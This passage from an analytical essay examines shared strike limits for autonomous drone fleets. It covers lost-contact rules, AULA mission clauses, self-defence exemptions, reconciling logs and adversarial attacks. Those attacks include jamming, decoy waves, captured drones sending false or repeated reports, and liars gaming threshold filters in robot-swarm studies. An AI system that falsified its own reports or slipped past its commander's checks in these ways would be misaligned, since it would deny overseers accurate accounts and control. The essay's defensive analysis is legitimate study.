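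Sahoo proposes isolating the unresponsive drones and forming a new group from the others, which brings the fraction back to 4/4. The units that the missing drones hold must still count against the fleet limit. Isolation means excluding a drone from the network or confining it to an area. If jamming has already cut a drone off, excluding it achieves little at first but stops it from rejoining unchecked. Confining it works only if the boundary is already stored on board.

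The commander then tries to regain radio contact with the missing drones, physically retrieve them or deactivate them, starting with the most dangerous. This may require force. In September 2009, the crew of an MQ-9 Reaper lost control of the aircraft over Afghanistan, and an American fighter shot it down before it could leave the country's airspace.

### AULA's mission clauses

AULA, the legal scheme for registering AI agents, puts the rule for lost contact in the mission plan. The plan limits the area, the period and the classes of target, and the system's authority lapses outside those limits whether or not anyone can reach the system. The officer who approves the plan is recorded as the person who set the limits.

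Blycha and colleagues describe a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, where its operators expect the link to drop. Four clauses are loaded onto a dedicated chip in the drone before launch. The chip checks each manoeuvre against the clauses and blocks any that breaks them, with or without a link. Two more clauses stay on the ground, where software applies them to the drone's records once it reconnects. If the commander cancels the mission while the drone is out of contact, the cancellation takes effect when the link returns.

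AULA's rule is looser than the American one from 2012. It allows classes of target, such as any tank in a particular valley, while Directive 3000.09 required an operator to have selected an individual target or a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. The Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was looking for a class of target, propane tanks.

The three kinds of clause also don't limit the number of strikes. A drone that may attack radar vehicles in one valley until 3 a.m. may attack every one it finds. AULA's aggregate ceilings don't help, because a drone that has lost contact can't receive updates on how much the other drones have used. The plan would need another clause that sets each drone's share of the total.

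One AULA mechanism does fail safely. For chosen types of engagement, the system can't act until several officers approve, each using a separate control that supplies part of the credential. If jamming blocks those approvals, the strike can't go ahead. A commander could reserve this mechanism for actions such as destroying a bridge and let smaller strikes continue on shares. Blycha and colleagues leave AULA's use in lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

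### Should self-defence count?

If defensive fire uses no units, the limit of 25 becomes 25 + D, where D is the number of actions the fleet classes as defence. The limit no longer restricts D. If defensive fire uses units, a launcher may run out of them while missiles are still coming.

The best argument for exempting interceptions is that the limit exists to restrict the harm to the other side before a human decides again, and destroying an incoming missile adds almost nothing to that harm. The attacker also determines how many interceptions are necessary, so nobody can choose the right number in advance. A commander who counts interceptions toward a limit of 25 accepts that the 26th missile may hit a block of flats even though a loaded launcher could have fired at it. American rules of engagement treat unit self-defence as both a right and an obligation.

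The best argument against an exemption is that it covers whatever the fleet classes as defence, including mistakes like the one involving the Tornado. An exemption would also change which plans score well. A planner that has used up its strikes, but whose defensive strikes don't count against the limit, could fly drones into range of a radar, wait for it to lock on and destroy it in self-defence. If a government lost twelve radar sites this way, the damage would be the same as if the strikes had counted, and it may well see the flights as the attack.

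These arguments are about different targets, so a commander can accept both. Shots at missiles and uncrewed drones in flight could have a separate limit equal to the number of interceptors loaded, while every shot at a launcher, a radar or a crewed aircraft counts toward the 25. With 16 interceptors loaded, the software would never refuse a valid defensive shot, and the commander would know that total shots can't exceed 41 unless someone reloads. A crew could still mistake a jet for a missile, as in 2003, but the defensive limit would cap such shots at 16.

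The case for an exemption is also weaker when a drone is protecting only itself, because losing it costs money rather than lives. US policy has nonetheless widened its exemption. In 2012, supervised weapons could skip senior review if they defended crewed platforms or staffed installations. In 2023, the Department of Defense extended this to weapons defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, provided that they engage equipment and not people. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst quoted by Breaking Defense, said the change made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

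That exemption frees weapons from a review but not from any count of shots, and it applies only to weapons whose operator can stop an engagement. A drone meant to defend itself after losing contact has no such operator, so it seems to need the full review.

### When contact returns

A link that has been back for only three seconds may fail again, so a drone should stay under its fallback rule until it has exchanged records with the commander. Suppose the three disconnected drones were allowed to keep striking within their shares, and the other five have used their 10 units. The commander's account then has 18 units spent and 6 uncertain. When the three reconnect, their logs contain 2, 1 and 0 further strikes, so the updated account has 21 units spent and 3 available.

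The commander can merge the logs the same way bounded counters are merged. A drone's strikes have to go into the account even if the drone was in a minority group that had no authority to approve them. The crew can check a log against the munitions still on board. A drone that launched with eight and has struck three times should have five left. If it has four, the account should include the missing one until someone finds out what happened to it.

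The drone may also have acted on orders that the commander had already cancelled. In AULA, each record refers to the version of the orders the drone had when it acted. If the commander cancelled the mission at 1:30 and the drone struck at 1:40 without having received the message, an investigator can tell that the drone was following the latest orders it had. The strike uses up a unit whether or not the orders had been cancelled.

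If the three drones had been free to attack any approved target, they could have made 12 strikes and brought the total to 30. The account must then record 30 units against the limit of 25, because software that stops counting at the limit would hide the overshoot. All eight drones should hold fire, and the 5 extra units could be deducted from the next period's limit, leaving 20.

Under Sahoo's rules, some restrictions end automatically. In the scenario, the drones regain part of their freedom at minute 33, when the score recovers, but the commander doesn't verify the state of every drone until minute 45. Automatic release may be acceptable for surveillance, but a person should decide whether to lift restrictions on strikes, because a score can recover while the total is still over the limit.

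Sahoo requires the commander to authorise any new budget. After an incident in which the score fell below 0.6, investigators must reconstruct events from the logs and assign responsibility, but in the scenario this happens after the mission. If a higher authority set the fleet limit, that authority should decide whether to resume after an overshoot, rather than the commander whose fleet exceeded the limit. That authority also has to hear about the extra strikes quickly, because the other side may already have counted them.

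## How an opponent can exploit a shared limit

A limit gives the opponent something new to attack. If the eight drones stop after 25 strikes, an opponent can try to make them stop sooner, or wait until they have stopped before moving anything valuable. An opponent who can corrupt the count might also let the drones exceed 25 strikes without their commander noticing, then present the extra strikes as escalation. *The Irreversibility Budget* warns that a shared budget "itself becomes the target". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that whatever AI agents share helps them coordinate but also gives an attacker a way in.

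### Cutting links

If the shared account needs five votes out of eight, an opponent can stop the whole fleet by isolating four drones, without shooting anything down or knowing what the limit is. No public report describes a fleet in combat that votes before it strikes, so the evidence for this weakness comes from the proofs and radio tests described earlier.

The jammer's effect depends on the fallback rule. In the earlier example, when the jammer cut off three drones, the fleet lost six strikes if those drones had to stop. It lost none if they could continue within their shares, but nobody could correct them while they did so.

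An opponent may be able to stop drones without a jammer if the fleet's own safety rules restrict more drones than necessary. In Sahoo's scenario, three drones accepted false data, which led to frozen budgets for all eight. Freezing only the three would have kept the other five working, but the commander would first have had to be sure that those five hadn't accepted the same data.

### Decoys

A decoy makes a drone use up a unit of the shared limit on a worthless target. Russia already sends cheap decoys in large numbers to overload Ukraine's air defences. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) counts 5,131 launches in December 2025, of which 3,065 were strike drones, so about 40 percent were decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) forecasts more than 7,000 launches for May 2026, with decoys making up 30 to 40 percent. NV's *Russia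 attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) reports that decoys were still in use on the night before 1 November, when Russia launched 433 drones. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts the price of a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed-136 attack drone at $50,000 to $70,000.

The war between the United States and Iran shows what an opponent gains when a defender runs low on interceptors. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported on 30 July that analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of the prewar number. They estimated that it had 234 to 278 interceptors, down from 452, for THAAD, the other main American defence against ballistic missiles. Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) quotes an unnamed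 American defence official who called the shortage in Europe "beyond critical", and a NATO spokesman who denied it. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) cites a New York Times report that President Trump shelved plans to escalate against Iran partly because interceptor stocks were low. The effects can also start well before a stock runs out. Park's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warns that low stocks may force the United States and its partners to take more risks with interceptions.

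All these figures concern ammunition, not authorised limits. American and allied forces fired the Patriots at Iranian missiles and drones, so the depletion figures don't show how well decoys work either. But whether the constraint is ammunition or a limit, the defender has a fixed supply and often has to act before it can tell a real target from a fake one, while the opponent chooses how many fakes to send. A limit is easier to restore, since a commander can raise it with one order, while new interceptors take years. It is also easier to exhaust, because the eight drones carry 64 munitions but may use only 25.

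If 40 percent of the apparent targets are decoys and the drones can't tell the difference, 25 units allow about 15 strikes on real targets. If the drones recognise half the decoys, the figure rises to about 19. Better recognition takes longer, because a drone may have to fly closer or wait for a second drone's view. Stricter recognition also makes drones reject some real targets.

A fleet that counted interceptions toward its 25 units would be worse off, because 25 Gerbera decoys would exhaust the limit at a total cost of $50,000 to $75,000, roughly the price of one Shahed. This is another reason to give interceptions the separate limit described earlier. Decoys could still empty the launchers, but they could do that even if the software had no limit.

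Ukraine has responded to mass attacks mainly with cheaper defences. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* describes how Russia accepted losing more than 75 percent of its drones to wear down the defences, and how Ukraine turned increasingly to electronic warfare instead of shooting at every drone. In 2026 Ukraine also scaled up interceptor drones, which had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones by May, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). Russia then shifted partly to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted fell. A fleet limit that scores actions by their effect could similarly count inspecting or jamming a suspicious object as only a few units. That would save units for a while, but the opponent might need only a few months to build a better decoy.

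Returning the unit after a strike turns out to have hit a decoy would usually be a mistake. A bomb that hits a wooden radar still explodes on the opponent's territory, possibly near people, and a captured drone could recover its units by reporting every target as a decoy. *The Irreversibility Budget* lists manipulated refunds among the attacks to expect.

### Containing a wave of decoys

Sub-limits stop one wave from using up the fleet's whole limit. If the fleet may make at most 10 of its 25 strikes in any one area, decoys there can use up no more than 10. In the purchasing simulation, capping each agent at 5 percent of the budget meant an attacker could move $200,000 instead of $459,000. The drawback is that ten real launchers and ten real radars in one area exceed the sub-limit just as twenty decoys do.

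The commander can also protect a reserve that only a person may release. If 5 of the 25 units are protected, decoys that fool the drones can use up only 20, and the opponent must also fool the commander to use up the other 5. But a jammer can keep the drones from getting those 5 units, as it can with any central reserve.

Once the ordinary limit is gone, the drones will ask for more, and the opponent's next target is the commander's judgement. A tired commander who has approved six urgent requests will probably approve the seventh. *The Irreversibility Budget* therefore recommends a cap on how fast a person can approve exceptions. If the limit is B and the commander may approve at most h extra units an hour, the fleet can make no more than

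B + h × t

strikes in t hours. With a limit of 25 and 10 extra units an hour, that is 55 strikes in three hours. Whoever sets the limit should treat 55 as the real one. A cap on approvals also binds when the requests are genuine, so a commander facing a real offensive may have to go to a higher authority.

### False and repeated reports

If drone 4 has struck twice but the account receives a report of eight strikes, the fleet will stop six strikes too early. If it receives a report of no strikes, the fleet can exceed its limit by two.

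Authentication keeps outsiders from sending such reports. Each drone signs its messages with a secret key, and the others check the signature with a matching public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, and changing one digit in a signed report makes the signature invalid. An opponent can still record a genuine report and resend it later, which is another reason to number the reports and send running totals. These measures make every message longer, and the crew has to load the right keys before launch, including those of any replacement drone.

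A captured drone can still sign false reports. Eight drones can reach agreement even if up to two of them send false messages, but the agreement guarantees only that the uncompromised drones all record the same report from drone 4, not that the report is true.

A drone that took off with eight munitions can't have struck 20 times, so the other drones can reject that false report at once. Under-reporting is harder to catch from a distance. One safeguard is to have the weapon-release computer sign its count with its own key, so that an attacker who controls only the targeting software can't alter it. This needs extra hardware on every drone, and it fails if the attacker also gets into the release computer.

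Shares have their own weakness if drones can transfer units in flight. A captured drone with 3 units could transfer the same 3 units to each of the other seven. If jamming keeps those seven from communicating with each other, they will count 21 extra units as valid and, with their own 21, could make 42 strikes. To prevent this, a receiving drone could wait until a quorum has confirmed the transfer, but then transfers stop whenever the fleet can't reach a quorum. The commander could instead forbid transfers after launch and accept more stranded units.

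### Robots that lie

Experiments with small ground robots show that a group can sometimes, without outside help, neutralise members that report false data. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023), up to 24 physical robots drove over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated how much of it was white. The correct answer was 25 percent, but some robots always reported 0 percent. Every robot had to spend digital tokens to submit an estimate to a shared ledger. A program on the ledger rewarded robots whose estimates were close to the group's and gave nothing for outliers, so the robots reporting 0 percent eventually ran out of tokens and could no longer submit.

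When no robots sent false reports, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots (37.5 percent) did, it stayed below 2.2 points, while a plain average of the reports would have been about 9 points too low. The main drawback was that the group took longer to settle on an answer when the program was rejecting many of the estimates. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting only five times with real robots, but 20 simulated runs per setting gave similar results.

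The method works because the honest robots all measure the same floor, so a false report stands out. Strike counts can differ even when every drone reports correctly. A drone that has found the targets may report five strikes while its neighbours report none, and a program that rejected outliers would reject its report.

The robots' filter was also vulnerable to liars who knew its threshold, which matters for any published limit. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated such liars against a program that rejected estimates more than 0.10 from the group's average. The liars reported 0.09 below the average, and the program accepted their reports. This lowered the average, and they then reported 0.09 below the new one. In another simulation, liars made up half of the initial robots and drove the average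 toward zero, so the filter rejected the correct estimates of honest robots that joined later.

Zakir and colleagues let the robots vote on which members to remove instead. Each robot lists the members it suspects of lying, using its own test that the others can't see, and the group removes any robot that appears on at least half of the lists. New robots must submit valid estimates before they can vote. In one experiment, the researchers kept adding liars to an honest group of 12, including two more for every robot removed. Liars at times made up the whole group when newcomers could vote after one valid estimate. When newcomers needed ten, the liars' share still peaked at 80 percent, but it fell below a third after the researchers stopped adding them.

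The robots also voted out honest members, especially when the liars were subtle. If they removed too many members, the ledger could stall and block further removals. An opponent could therefore try to make honest members look guilty and let the group shut itself down. The simulations had ten runs per setting, and there were only a few demonstrations on real robots. The subtle liars varied their reports slightly to avoid looking identical, but they didn't otherwise adapt to the new test.

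Probation would suit a fleet that receives replacement drones during a mission, if enough established members remain to form a quorum. Removing a suspect drone must not release its units, just as with a drone that has vanished.

Sahoo suggests another check, in which the commander occasionally sends small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders and sees whether each drone responds properly. This could expose a drone that has stopped obeying, but not a captured drone that follows the harmless orders and sends false reports only about strikes.

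### Leaders and large shares

If a fleet keeps its only account on one machine, the fleet stops when that machine does. Air defence has a similar weak point, because interceptors are useless without a radar. According to Small Wars Journal, the United States has 13 THAAD radars, and a few missiles could reduce them to ten or fewer.

Even if the drones can elect a new leader, an opponent can attack each new leader in turn, and the fleet can't reserve units during an election. The leader may also be easy to identify, since it exchanges more messages than the others. Changing leaders regularly and sending dummy messages would help to hide it, but the changes would interrupt reservations more often and the dummy messages would use radio capacity. Zakir and colleagues propose term limits and recall votes for robot leaders, but they haven't tested either.

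An opponent does more damage by capturing the leader than by destroying it. Raft assumes that a leader may crash but won't send false messages, so a captured leader could tell drone 7 that the fleet has approved its strike when no drone has voted. The release computer on each drone should therefore require signed votes from a quorum and not rely on the leader's message. Those signatures have to travel over the same radio links, which makes each approval slower and easier to jam.

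An opponent who captures enough drones could control the swarm's vote. Kim (2022), in *Advanced Drone Swarm Security by Using Blockchain Governance Game*, calculates when a swarm of 20 drones should bring in trusted reserves to keep an attacker from gaining a majority. The work is purely theoretical, and its assumed figures favour the defence, with the swarm worth $30,000 and the reserves costing at most $27. In a war, holding a drone back to vote costs far more than that because the drone can't fly the mission.

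When the commander divides the limit in advance, the drones with the most units are the most valuable ones for the opponent to attack. Equal shares remove this reason to single out particular drones, but they also send too few units to the places where the commander expects most targets.

### When the opponent knows the number

Suppose a fleet shares a limit of 25 strikes a night, which renews at midnight. An opponent who has counted 25 strikes by 11 p.m. has an hour to move a convoy safely. If the opponent has counted only 20, five decoys may be enough to draw the remaining strikes and let the convoy move safely sooner.

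Keeping the limit secret may not protect it for long. The Pentagon refuses to discuss its missile stocks for security reasons, yet analysts at CSIS published an estimate of its Patriot stock whose high and low figures differed by only 68 missiles. An opponent who sees a fleet stop after 25 strikes on three different nights can guess the limit. A captured drone may also reveal it. Under a shared account, every drone that keeps a copy stores both the limit and the amount used, whereas a drone with a fixed share only needs to store its own share.

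An opponent learns less from counting strikes if the limit varies. The idea comes from security games, a branch of game theory in which a defender commits to a random strategy because an attacker could exploit any fixed pattern. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite ARMOR, a system that used this approach at Los Angeles International Airport. A commander could draw each night's limit at random from 15 to 25. When the opponent counts the 20th strike, the chance that it was the last is only one in six. The fleet never exceeds 25 strikes, but its average limit falls to 20, five fewer per night than a fixed limit of 25 would allow. The opponent can also test whether the fleet has reached its limit by showing a decoy and seeing whether a drone attacks it.

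A rolling 24-hour window removes the midnight reset, but an opponent who has noted the time of each strike can work out when each unit of the strike allowance will return. Adding a random delay to each return makes this harder. The delay must only lengthen the wait, because returning a unit early would allow more than 25 strikes in 24 hours.

A secret limit can't signal restraint. If a fleet stops after 25 strikes because its software blocks a 26th, the other government sees only that the strikes have stopped. It may conclude that the drones have run out of ammunition, or that a second wave is coming. A government has to announce the limit to reassure an opponent, but doing so also helps the opponent plan around it.

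A partial solution is to announce a ceiling of 25 and keep each night's lower limit secret. The opponent then knows the worst case but not when the fleet will stop. However, the opponent cannot inspect the software and has to take the announcement on trust, and one overshoot would do more political damage after a public promise than under a secret limit.

### Three designs under attack

The table shows how many strikes on real targets a fleet of eight drones can still make under each of three attacks. The drones have just taken off with eight munitions each. They have either a cap of 5 units each with no common count, one shared account of 25 units with no cap on each drone, or a fixed share of 3 units each. The opponent tries one attack at a time. A jammer cuts one drone off from the other seven, a captured drone sends false requests but doesn't fire, or a decoy wave puts 20 convincing decoys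 in front of three of the drones.

| Attack | Caps of 5 each | Shared account of 25 | Shares of 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 25 | 24 |
| One jammed link | 40 | 25, none by the isolated drone | 24, up to 3 by the isolated drone |
| One captured drone | 35 | 0 | 21 |
| One decoy wave | 25 | 5 | 15 |

The per-drone caps appear to do best only because they never limited the fleet to 25 strikes. After the decoy wave, three drones have made 15 strikes on decoys and the other five can make 25 more, for a total of 40.

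The shared account handles the jammed link well but fails against the captured drone, which reserves all 25 units and never uses them. This attack works because a unit stays reserved when the system doesn't know whether it was used, a rule that prevents overshoot after a crash. Capping each drone at 5 units, counting both strikes and reservations, would leave 20 units after the capture and 10 after the decoy wave.

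Fixed shares lose the least while keeping the total within the limit. The three drones that meet the decoys use up their 9 units, and the other five drones keep their 15. But those five may have no real targets nearby, and they can't pass their units to a drone that does.

The table also assumes the captured drone's release computer still works properly. If the opponent has rewritten its software, the drone can fire all eight munitions under any of the three designs, because the only remaining limit is the number the crew loaded.
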